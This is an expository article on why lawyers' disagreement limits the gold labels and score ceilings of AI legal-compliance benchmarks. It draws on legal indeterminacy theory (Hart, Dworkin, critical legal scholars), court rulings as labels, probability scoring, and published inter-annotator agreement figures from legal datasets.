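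The two lawyers used "lawful" 70% of the time, which is why their kappa was 0.52. If the same mix applies to clear and contested cases, about 52 transcripts are clear, and on the other 48 each lawyer has a 70% chance of saying "lawful". This lopsided version fits the lawyers' table as well. The best expected scores under each explanation are:

| Explanation of the 80% agreement | Against one lawyer | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
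|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, each lawyer 88.7% accurate | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 52 clear cases, 48 on which lawyers lean 70 to 30 | 85.7% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| 60 clear cases, 40 on which lawyers divide evenly | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Even with a third lawyer, raw agreement wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because each one implies that all three lawyers would agree on 70 transcripts.

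The scores in the middle row rise because a larger panel more reliably reflects which way the profession leans. A system that always predicted this lean would match a five-lawyer majority on 92.2% of transcripts, above even the exact version of Xu and colleagues' bound (91.7% for five lawyers). Given enough transcripts, the system would qualify under their method as more accurate than the average lawyer, although 48 of every 100 transcripts might have no right answer.

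The figures for one lawyer follow from a general rule used in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022). The lowest error any system can expect against a single yes-or-no label is the average share of people who hold the minority view. Under the error model, that share is 11.3% on every transcript. Under the even split, it is zero on 60 transcripts and 50% on the other 40, which averages 20%.

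A small panel gives a poor estimate of that share. With only two lawyers, the estimated share is 50% on the 20 transcripts where they disagree and zero on the rest. The average is 10%, which suggests a ceiling of 90%, too high under all three explanations.

Extra lawyers are still useful under the split model, because they help identify the clear cases. Two lawyers agree on 80 transcripts, but 20 of those are contested cases on which they happened to give the same answer. Five lawyers would be unanimous on about 62, and only two or three of those would be contested.

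Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing systems only on items the annotators agree on, and reporting how many of those agreements could be due to chance. In one of their examples, two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.8. As many as 125 of the 900 agreements could be due to chance, and these alone could put one system 35 correct answers ahead of another that is equally good.

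### Lawyers who make the same mistakes

Averaging can fail even when every question has a right answer, if the lawyers' mistakes aren't independent. Lawyers study from the same textbooks and consult the same commentaries, and those who label a benchmark often attend the same briefing. In Marino and colleagues' study, a co-author briefed all six experts. Such a briefing can raise agreement by clearing up confusion, but it can also raise agreement on the wrong answer if the instructor has misread a provision.

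Suppose all lawyers share a misreading that makes them wrong on the same ten of 100 transcripts, and they err independently on the other 90. If each is right on about 87% of those 90, two lawyers will agree on 80 of the 100. A faultless system would score 78.5% against one lawyer, slightly below the 80% rate at which two lawyers agree. It would score 86.0% against a majority of three, 88.5% against a majority of five, and no more than 90% against a panel of any size, whereas a system that shared the misreading could score up to 100%.

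A standard formula converts a panel of n voters into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between voters. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

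Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models answered questions from three datasets about what follows from a short text or what best explains it, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset, their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Methods that give more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of this gap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten AI graders were worth 3.5 independent ones.

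By the same measure, Kohli estimated that the human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people share mistakes too, though less than the language models did. These weren't legal tasks, and lawyers might well share more mistakes than ordinary annotators because they have a common training.

### The same uncertainty in real data

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had implicitly applied particular articles, and they agreed 66.6% of the time. If their disagreements were independent mistakes, each annotator was about 79% accurate, and a system that made no mistakes would be expected to match the majority of three such annotators about 88% of the time. If the disagreements instead came from questions on which experts split evenly, only a third of the cases were clear, and no system could be expected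 to match any panel's majority more than 67% of the time. The paper suggests that at least some of the disputed cases were ambiguous.

Statistical methods for separating error from ambiguity can also give very different answers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimated how much of one system's error in recognising emotions was unavoidable because people disagree. With only about three annotators per text, the estimates ranged from 38% to 103% of the error, depending on the method.

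The ceiling therefore depends on why the lawyers disagree as well as how often. Replacing one lawyer with a panel of five raises the ceiling on the 100 transcripts by ten points if the disagreements are independent mistakes, but leaves it at 80% if the questions are evenly contested.

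## The view that some legal questions have no single right answer

The split model assumes that lawyers can disagree without anyone making a mistake, an idea much older than AI benchmarks. Legal philosophers use the term legal indeterminacy for situations where statutes, rulings and other legal materials do not fix one correct answer to a question. If a case is indeterminate, its gold label records somebody's choice. This matters more for a compliance benchmark if such cases are common. Philosophers disagree about how common they are, with answers ranging from almost no cases to all of them.

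### Vehicles in the park

The standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the example in 1958. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear applications the rule's core and the uncertain ones its penumbra. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) writes that Hart almost certainly took the example from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against transporting stolen vehicles.

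Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, explains why every rule has a penumbra, a feature he calls open texture. Part of the reason is that rules rely on general words. These words work because people agree on the familiar examples, but a new case may share some features of those examples and lack others. Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words.

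The other reason is that lawmakers can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they missed. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose peace and quiet over the convenience of drivers. If they never thought about a child's electric toy car, they never chose between quiet and the child's enjoyment, and somebody has to make that choice when a case involving one comes up.

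Hart expects the decision-maker to ask whether the toy car is similar enough to a real one in the respects that matter to the rule's purpose. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 essay in which Hart treated discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. But two careful people can reason this way and still reach different answers.

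Some rules have a much larger penumbra than others. Hart contrasts the rule against killing, which has few exceptions, with standards such as "reasonable care" or a "fair rate". Only the extremes of such a standard are clear in advance, and Hart thinks the difficult real cases fall between them. He says the authority fixing a fair rate cannot treat these cases as having "one uniquely correct answer". On Hart's account, we would expect lawyers to agree readily that an agent broke a flat ban on scraping, and to disagree much more often about whether it collected more data than necessary.

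Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected that even a rule's core meaning can be unsettled. As Schauer recounts, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

A case can therefore look clear from a rule's wording and become contested once a lawyer considers the rule's purpose. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of interpretive method, such as textualism or purposivism, among the decisions that designers of law-following AI have to make, and they deliberately leave the dispute between legal theories open. Two lawyers who use different methods might each apply their own correctly and still give the truck opposite labels.

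### Dworkin's argument that hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin is the best-known opponent of this view. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious. Few of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now equally divided over it. Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer, even though the case looks like an ideal example of Hart's penumbra.

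Dworkin starts by noting that lawyers talk about a contract as either valid or invalid, with nothing in between, even when they disagree about which it is. A question can have a right answer even when people are uncertain what it is. Historians can't be sure whether Richard III murdered the princes, but he either did or he didn't. A legal system could create a middle category, such as an "inchoate" contract that judges may enforce or not as they think best, but Dworkin sees no evidence that ours has one.

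Dworkin thinks the most influential argument against single right answers is that a legal claim can't be true if reasonable lawyers still disagree about it once they know all the facts. If this were correct, persistent disagreement about a legal question would prove that it has no right answer. He replies by imagining a group of scholars who discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, the scholars may assert only what Dickens wrote or implied, and many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote. Most of the interesting questions then have an answer, although nobody can prove it and competent scholars may disagree about it.

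In Dworkin's view, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than it supports the opposite claim. A good justification has to fit the existing law, and if two fit equally well, the better one has the sounder political morality. A claim and its opposite can still tie, just as scholars can't say whether a character in a novel has type A blood if nothing in the novel makes it more or less likely. But a modern legal system contains so much settled law that Dworkin expects cases without a right answer to be extremely rare. Hart was not persuaded, and he still described the law as partly indeterminate in a postscript published in 1994, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes.

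If Dworkin is right, then whenever two lawyers give a case opposite labels, at least one of them is mistaken, as the error model assumes. But the majority of a larger panel could still be wrong and the minority right, because lawyers who share a mistaken theory of political morality tend to make the same mistakes.

Dworkin also offers no test for settling who is right. He expects lawyers to dispute any example of a case without a right answer, and they would presumably also dispute any proposed right answer to a hard case. Researchers who accept his theory can be confident that a contested case has a correct label, but they have no agreed way to identify it.

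Dworkin's theory also gives less assurance of a single right answer in new areas of law. He concedes that two justifications may fit equally well in an immature legal system with few settled rules. This concession may apply to the recent EU AI Act, on which courts have had little time to rule, although Dworkin's supporters could reply that the rest of EU law helps to settle its meaning.

### Whether every case is indeterminate

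The critical legal scholars, a mainly American movement prominent in the 1980s, went much further than Hart. Their strongest claim, as Solum (1987) summarises it in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, was that existing law allows a judge to justify any result in any case. David Kairys, one of the movement's leading writers, argued that social and political judgements really decide cases, and that decisions form a pattern because judges have similar backgrounds. If so, even near-perfect agreement among lawyers might reflect only their similar upbringing and training.

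These scholars often tried to show that every rule has a counter-rule. Solum quotes an example from Duncan Kennedy about contracts. If two parties agree to increase what one of them owes, and that party gets nothing in return, the change isn't enforceable. But a judge can enforce it by finding that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one. If the judge is always free to choose between the two rules, neither rule determines the outcome.

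The usual reply to the claim that every case is indeterminate is that some cases are easy. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) traces this argument to Schauer. Solum points out that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the writer Gore Vidal, and that a homeowner who eats ice cream in private breaks no law. Either example is enough to refute the claim, since it takes only one easy case.

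Solum also argues that the law can restrict the possible answers without reducing them to one. He calls the law determinate on a case if a judge could reconcile only one result with it, indeterminate if a judge could reconcile every imaginable result with it, and underdeterminate if a judge could reconcile several but not all. Girardeau Spann had argued that even the rule that an American president must be at least 35 is open to interpretation, because a court could treat it as a rule about maturity and admit a precocious 34-year-old. Solum replies that this reading would still exclude a very immature eleven-year-old, so the rule would not be indeterminate.

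Leiter (1995) argues in *Legal Indeterminacy* that Solum makes far too much of this distinction. People who worry about whether judges' decisions are legitimate need only show that the law allows more than one outcome, because the law then doesn't constrain the judge's choice between them.

If a judge could reconcile both "lawful" and "unlawful" with the law, neither yes-or-no label is wrong. A graded scale can still have wrong answers even when it has no single right one. On Marino and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, for example, the legal materials might rule out a 1 or a 2 but leave 3, 4 and 5 equally defensible. A benchmark could then mark a 1 as wrong without treating a 5 as better than a 4.

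Leiter also finds many of the easy cases unconvincing. He notes that Solum and Ken Kress, another critic of the radical view, both give examples such as writing an article's first paragraph, which doesn't violate the antitrust laws. Nobody would ever litigate that, so it reveals very little about whether antitrust law is determinate. But litigated cases are just as unrepresentative. Schauer quotes the legal realist Karl Llewellyn, who compared their place among disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life.

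Both kinds of selection can affect a compliance benchmark. A benchmark made from reported court cases will probably contain many more contested cases than an agent encounters in ordinary work, while one made from routine transcripts may contain hardly any. The share of contested cases in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much of the law is indeterminate.

The radical thesis fails, but Leiter points out that Solum, one of its critics, accepts that more than one outcome is justifiable in "many, but not all, actual cases". Leiter adds that easy cases are easy only at a particular time. A new technology or a change in legal opinion can make a clear case contested, so a gold label that nearly every lawyer accepts today may not last.

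### Court rulings as gold labels

Courts settle disputes, so their rulings may seem able to supply the missing gold labels. Some sceptics about legal rules have even held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

Hart answers with an analogy to a game. The players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, their own tallies no longer affect the result. The scorer still has a duty to apply the same rule, but may fail to do so through an honest mistake, drunkenness or deliberate abuse. The ruling then stands even though it is wrong. In a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can never be wrong. He concludes that courts' rulings, like the official scorer's, are final but not infallible.

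When a case falls within the core of a rule, there is already a right answer, and a court can get it wrong. A benchmark that uses a mistaken ruling as its gold label will penalise a system that read the law correctly.

In the penumbra, the court's choice creates the answer. Hart writes that one unsettled question about the British Parliament's powers has "no answer—only answers" until a court decides it. A lawyer or AI system that gave the opposite answer before the ruling made no mistake. Researchers can fairly use the ruling to test whether a system knows the current law, but they shouldn't use it to grade what an agent did before it, unless they believe the ruling revealed an answer that already existed.

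Dworkin believes that legal questions usually have a single right answer, but he allows that judges can miss it. He says that in a case with a dissent, the majority and the minority may both be wrong. Under either theory, therefore, researchers cannot treat a ruling as proof of what the right answer was before the court ruled.

### How much depends on the judge

Rulings are less convenient as labels when judges disagree, and two well-known American studies found large differences between judges. In one of them, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same 20 case files and asked what sentence they would impose in each. The judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant in 16 of the 20 cases. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years with a $65,000 fine.

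These startling differences are weak evidence that the law on who has committed a crime is indeterminate. Nobody asked the judges whether the defendants were guilty, and federal judges at that time had wide discretion over sentences. Dworkin himself uses sentencing as an example of a decision that the law leaves to the judge. If a statute allows three to five years, a judge who chooses three and another who chooses five have both followed it.

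Asylum decisions are more like compliance judgements, because the judge applies a legal test and either grants or refuses asylum. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often different judges granted asylum. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If the two judges' caseloads were similar, and both had decided the same 100 cases at these rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83.

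The gap shows that a single judge's ruling can be a very unreliable gold label, even though it settles the case for the applicant. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement was about the law. The judges may have differed mainly in how readily they believed applicants, and at least one of them may often have been wrong.

### Rulings that might have gone otherwise

Many disputes never get a ruling, and most rulings never reach the highest court. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, coined the term "label indeterminacy" for data in which some true labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them depends on unverifiable assumptions. They were studying recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would otherwise have recovered.

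Steging and Zbiegień (2025) apply the idea to lawsuits in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. When the parties settle, nobody learns how the court would have ruled, and when the losing side doesn't appeal, nobody learns whether a higher court would have disagreed. They distinguish this problem from legal indeterminacy. A settled dispute may have had a clear legal answer that no court gave.

They tested how much the problem matters on cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges first hears most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final word on the few that reach it. Leaving out the cases that the Grand Chamber never heard would distort the data, because among cases from before 2015, the Chambers found a violation in 87% and the Grand Chamber in 63%.

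Steging and Zbiegień treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as the truth and the Chambers' as uncertain. They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, including keeping the original rulings, counting a violation if at least one judge had voted for it, using the share of the seven judges who had voted for a violation, and keeping only the unanimous cases. They trained a language model on each version using seven different samples of cases, for 63 training runs in all.

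For one case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough for a case to count as a violation, and 0.02 when the training data included only unanimous Chamber cases. Steging and Zbiegień found nothing unusual in the case to explain the gap.

The models predicted poorly, however. On the 34 Grand Chamber test cases, the best method's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the rulings, so weak models may explain some of the gap. Training on the judges' vote shares did not clearly improve predictions, since on the Chamber cases it produced a correlation of 0.14, the same as training on the original rulings. The experiment shows that an arbitrary choice about labels can change a model's predictions, but it gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

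### Scoring a system against the spread of labels

People who think some legal questions have no single right answer usually want a benchmark to keep every lawyer's label. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a wider movement in machine learning that treats disagreement between annotators as information. They argue that some tasks have no true label, either because the instructions are ambiguous or because reasonable people who fully understand them still disagree. Using only the majority label hides this disagreement by discarding the minority's answers.

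*Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in law. Nine Italian law professionals marked the sections of 50 court judgments, with no gold standard and no senior lawyer to settle disputes. The project still tried to remove avoidable confusion by having the annotators revise the instructions together over three meetings before labeling the judgments.

The main reason to keep a split among lawyers labelling a transcript is that it may show how far the law settles the question. The reasons are somewhat different in much of the research that Fleisig and colleagues discuss, which concerns tasks such as detecting hate speech. In those tasks, people's backgrounds influence their judgements, and a majority vote can override the views of the people most affected. A lawyer, by contrast, is supposed to report what the law requires, whatever their own perspective.

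Suppose an agent copies customer records to an outside service, and seven of ten lawyers label this "unlawful". Under majority scoring, the gold label is "unlawful", and an AI system that gives this answer gets full marks. But the label can depend on which lawyers are asked, since 22 of the 120 possible three-lawyer panels drawn from these ten would have produced the gold label "lawful".

Probability scoring asks the system for the probability, p, that a lawyer would label the conduct "unlawful", and compares its answer with all ten labels. A common measure is the squared error, or Brier score. If "unlawful" counts as 1 and "lawful" as 0, the average error is:

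0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The error is lowest when p is 0.7, the share of lawyers who said "unlawful". The remaining error of 0.21 comes from the lawyers' disagreement, so no system can avoid it.

| System's probability of "unlawful" | Majority scoring | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Right | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.210 |
| 0.51 | Right | 0.246 |
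| 0.49 | Wrong | 0.254 |
| 0.00 | Wrong | 0.700 |

Majority scoring gives opposite grades to systems that answer 0.51 and 0.49, although those answers hardly differ, and the same grade to systems that answer 0.51 and 1.00. Squared error avoids both problems. If the benchmark instead used the plain distance between p and each label, the average error would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 1, so a system would get its best score by reporting complete certainty.

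An agent graded on its conduct doesn't state a probability, but the benchmark can still account for the spread of lawyers' opinions by counting the copied records as 0.7 of a violation. If an agent takes ten actions and three lawyers in ten consider each one unlawful, it has committed no violations under majority scoring and three under this method. Majority scoring would never penalise an agent for actions that a slim majority of lawyers considered lawful, however many it took.

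Ten lawyers give only a rough estimate of how the whole profession would divide. If seven of the ten think the conduct unlawful, the share of all lawyers who think so could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The same uncertainty affects any figure calculated from the split, including entropy, which measures how evenly opinion is divided.

How much lawyers disagree may also depend on whether researchers ask them for a finding of fact or a verdict. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to say that a rule, such as a dress code, had been broken than to say that the relevant factual features were present.

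The problem is more serious if the three lawyers in the minority misread the statute. A system that correctly answers 1.00 then gets an error of 0.300, while one that predicts the lawyers' mistakes and answers 0.70 gets 0.210. Probability scoring measures how well a system predicts lawyers, so it is a good test of legal knowledge only to the extent that their disagreement comes from the law. As a partial check, Fleisig and colleagues suggest including cases on which no reasonable disagreement is possible, to identify careless annotators.

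### Why somebody still has to decide

An agent has to decide whether to send a file, and a regulator whether to find a breach, even when the law doesn't determine the answer. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that AI models usually produce one output and that researchers have few ways to grade it except by comparing it with a majority label. Most research that keeps annotators' disagreements still uses majority labels for the final evaluation.

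The spread can still help an agent decide, once someone has specified how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose doing something that a later judge calls unlawful is nine times as bad as holding back from something the judge would have allowed. If q is the probability that the judge will say "unlawful", the agent should hold back when 9 × q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when q is above 10%. It should then hold back even if only two lawyers in ten object to the action.

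If acting unlawfully and holding back unnecessarily are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should do whatever most lawyers would approve. If holding back is three times as bad, perhaps because a patient urgently needs help, the threshold rises to 75%, and the agent should act even if 70% of lawyers would call the action unlawful. Majority scoring therefore makes sense as a guide to action when the two mistakes are equally bad, but they seldom are when one of them is breaking the law.

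The calculation depends on the probability that a future judge will object, and lawyers' own opinions may be a poor estimate of it. Hart says that in the area of open texture, often all a lawyer can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". Seven of ten lawyers might think copying customer records is unlawful, while nine of the ten expect a court to allow it. Researchers who want to keep the spread of lawyers' answers therefore have to decide whether to ask them if the conduct is lawful or if a court would allow it. When wrongly copying the records and wrongly refusing to copy them are equally bad, the two sets of answers would give an agent opposite advice.

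A regulator's decision can also change the labels. Before the regulator rules on the copied records, a seven-to-three split may accurately describe the state of the law. Once an authoritative ruling settles the question, the three lawyers whose view it rejected will usually follow it when they label later cases, even if they think it was wrong. A benchmark that kept the old split would then penalise a system for confidently stating the new law.

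## How often lawyers agree, from finding a clause to judging a breach

Researchers have measured agreement between people with legal training on questions ranging from where a regulation cites another law to whether an AI system breaches one. Braun, whose review found that legal datasets keep no trace of conflicting labels, also collected the agreement figures published with those datasets. According to the summary in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, the 29 publications averaged 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure for three or more graders) and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. The highest alpha was 0.78, below the 0.800 that Krippendorff's rule requires.

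The same kappa can mean different rates of agreement, depending on the mix of labels. At a kappa of 0.76, two lawyers who each label half the cases "lawful" would agree on 88 in 100, while two who each label 90% of them "lawful" would agree on about 96. The three averages also come from different groups of datasets, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.677 may reflect the datasets rather than the statistics. The averages leave out every dataset whose makers reported no figure, perhaps in some cases because the figure was poor. Since the datasets contain only final labels, nobody can calculate one statistic for all of them.

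Newer studies still don't always measure agreement. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, had two annotators assess 12 online tools that tell companies what the AI Act requires of them. The annotators worked independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Tao and colleagues calculated no agreement statistic because the task was small, so readers see only the consensus. Other researchers use a single grader, so there is no agreement to measure. According to Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, earlier research on explaining predicted court outcomes had relied on one expert's annotations, although it is well known that lawyers may assess the same facts differently.

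### From finding text to judging what it means

Lawyers agree easily on where one law mentions another. Two law students who marked such references in EU legislation reached a kappa of 0.91 on their first independent attempt. Three students who marked prohibitions reached an alpha of only 0.49, partly because prohibitions were rare.

Reading a contract takes more interpretation, though a well-designed form can limit how much. The students who labelled *MAUD* answered 92 standard questions about merger agreements by choosing from fixed lists of answers, which a mergers lawyer had designed for an American Bar Association study. The language models of 2023 scored worst on the three categories that attorneys also find hardest to review. One of these concerns "material adverse effect", roughly a deterioration in the target company serious enough to let the buyer withdraw. The clauses in these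 categories were also the longest, so the models may have struggled with length as much as with meaning.

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), senior lawyers, junior lawyers and legal process outsourcers (contractors who handle routine legal work) checked ten procurement contracts against a playbook, a list of standards that a company wants its contracts to meet. The study, by employees of the legal software company Onit, measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.72 for the senior lawyers, 0.77 for the junior lawyers, 1.00 for the outsourcers and 0.92 for all three groups together.

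These values are Cronbach's alpha, which is not comparable with Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha estimates how reliable a group's combined answers are, so it rises as the group grows, even if any two members agree no more than before. If lawyers' answers have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another, Cronbach's alpha is 0.67 for two lawyers, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. The pooled figure of 0.92 may therefore be due largely to the number of people in the pool. A value of 0.72 would mean an average correlation of about 0.46 in a group of three, but 0.34 in a group of five. Like an ordinary correlation, Cronbach's alpha is also not lowered when some lawyers are consistently stricter than others.

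The outsourcers gave identical answers, but they did not always agree with the senior lawyers, whose majority view was the standard. Their F1 score against that majority was 0.87, the same as that of the best language model in the study, a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Lawyers must also judge whether a source supports a claim made about it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. Three legal analysts with litigation experience judged whether each citation supported its claim. All three labelled the same ten citations from opinions and the same ten from briefs. They were unanimous on nine of the opinion citations and eight of the brief citations, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.86 for the opinions and −0.07 for the briefs.

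The mix of labels can explain a fall of that size, which is too large to come from one extra split in ten. The figures for the briefs fit only one pattern, in which all eight unanimous citations received the same label and a single analyst dissented on each of the other two. With 28 of the 30 labels identical, kappa's formula puts chance agreement at 88%, slightly above the analysts' actual pairwise agreement of 87%. Verma preferred Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the opinions and 0.85 for the briefs. Ten citations are too few for a precise estimate, however. Unanimity on nine of the ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

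Verma took the answer key from the corruptions themselves and used the analysts to check it. On average, the analysts agreed with the key on 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs, although one analyst agreed on only 77% and 70%. This much disagreement probably can't explain the models' worst results. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, for example, missed 40% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions.

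Agreement is lowest on whether a plain-language rewrite keeps a sentence's legal meaning. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 297 French sentences from Canadian insurance forms in plainer language. Five law students then scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how well it kept the original's legal meaning, including its details and exceptions, without misrepresenting the law. Their raw agreement was 26%, with an alpha of 0.10.

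The scoring method probably exaggerated the disagreement. The students first rated each sentence "accurate" (7 to 10), "seems imprecise" (2 to 6) or "off-track" (1), then subtracted a point from the top of that range for every error. Two students who found the same single error would give 9 and 5 if one chose "accurate" and the other "seems imprecise". Two of the five students were also consistently stricter and used "off-track" more often. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that these two may have used their expertise to infer context missing from the isolated sentences.

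The final label was the average of the five scores. If the alpha of 0.10 is treated as one student's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five a reliability of about 0.36. Even a perfect automatic scorer would then be expected to correlate with that average at only 0.60. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their scoring program to match these averages, so its training target was very noisy.

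The table runs roughly from questions that need little interpretation to questions that need a lot.

| Question | Graders | Statistic | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the text refer to another law? | Two law students | Cohen's kappa | 0.91 | *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, 2024 |
| Where does the text state a prohibition? | Three law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | Same study |
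| Which of 18 types of insurance clause is this? | Five law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | Beauchemin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Does the contract meet the playbook's standard? | Senior lawyers | Cronbach's alpha | 0.72 | Martin and colleagues, 2024 |
| Does the citation in a court opinion support the claim? | Three legal analysts | Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 | Verma, 2026 |
| Does the citation in a brief support the claim? | Three legal analysts | Fleiss' kappa | −0.07 | Same study |
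| Did the court implicitly apply this article? | Two annotators trained in French civil law | Raw agreement | 66.6% | *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, 2026 |
| Does the simpler sentence keep its legal meaning? | Five law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 | Beauchemin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Does the AI system comply with this article of the AI Act? | Three of six people with legal training | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 | Marino and colleagues, 2025 |

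Agreement doesn't fall steadily down the table. The question about the AI Act arguably requires the most judgement, yet its alpha is higher than those for spotting a prohibition or naming a type of clause. The studies differ in their graders, texts and mix of labels as well as in the question asked, so any of these could explain the difference between two rows.

Beauchemin and colleagues' students provide a better comparison, because the same five people judged the same 297 sentences in several ways. Their alpha was 0.55 when they named the type of clause and 0.10 when they judged whether the new sentence kept the clause's meaning. This is good evidence that agreement depends on the question. But their alpha was also only 0.18 on whether the new sentence was easier to read, which is hardly a legal question. People may find it hard to agree on ratings of quality even outside law.

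The same students agreed at similar rates on the type of clause (60%) and on readability (57%), but these raw figures are misleading because two people guessing would match much less often among 18 types than among four levels of readability. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is three times as high for the type of clause as for readability.

### Whether an AI system complies with the AI Act

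The AI Act figure, an alpha of 0.651, is the one in the table most relevant to a compliance benchmark. It comes from Marino and colleagues' 120 fictional documents, each scored by three of the six graders. The systems they describe had eight intended uses, from traffic safety to credit scoring.

Two graders account for much of the disagreement. One tended to score low, with a bias of −0.917 points on the five-point scale, and another tended to score high, with a bias of +0.600. Their scores for the same document would differ by about a point and a half on average, even if they ranked the documents in the same order. Without these two graders, alpha is 0.786, and the ratio of observed to chance disagreement used to calculate it falls by nearly two fifths, from 0.349 to 0.214.

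The figure of 0.786 overstates how much lawyers in general agree, because dropping the most extreme members of almost any group raises its agreement. Marino and colleagues kept all six graders in their main analysis to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. Still, the calculation suggests that the graders differed a good deal in how strict they were, as well as in how they read particular documents. A strict grader may think the Act demands something different, or may simply use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

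The graders disagreed most about Article 10, on data governance, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The scores for a typical document had a standard deviation of 0.638 under Article 10 and 0.612 under Article 15. For comparison, the standard deviation is 0.47 for scores of 3, 4 and 4, and 0.82 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. Both articles rely on open-ended standards. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Hart expected terms like that to leave most real cases unsettled.

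The largest disagreement was about Article 9, on risk management, where the three graders gave a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Because the scale measures the probability of compliance, a 1 and a 5 are confident opposite answers. Taking the mean instead of the median would have produced a gold label of 3.67, a level of doubt that none of the three had expressed.

The graders could also mark a case as difficult, which might have been an easy way to identify contested cases, but they seldom did. Marino and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to recognise which cases are hard. A grader who finds an answer obvious has no reason to suspect that a colleague finds the opposite answer obvious.

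Some features of the documents probably helped the graders to agree. The language model was told to plant a breach in about two thirds of them. The breaches were supposed to be subtle, but a grader who found one still had a strong clue to the intended answer. Real companies' documents might contain several doubtful points and no planted flaw. The scores were also well spread, with 111 fives and 56 ones among the 360, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and therefore alpha.

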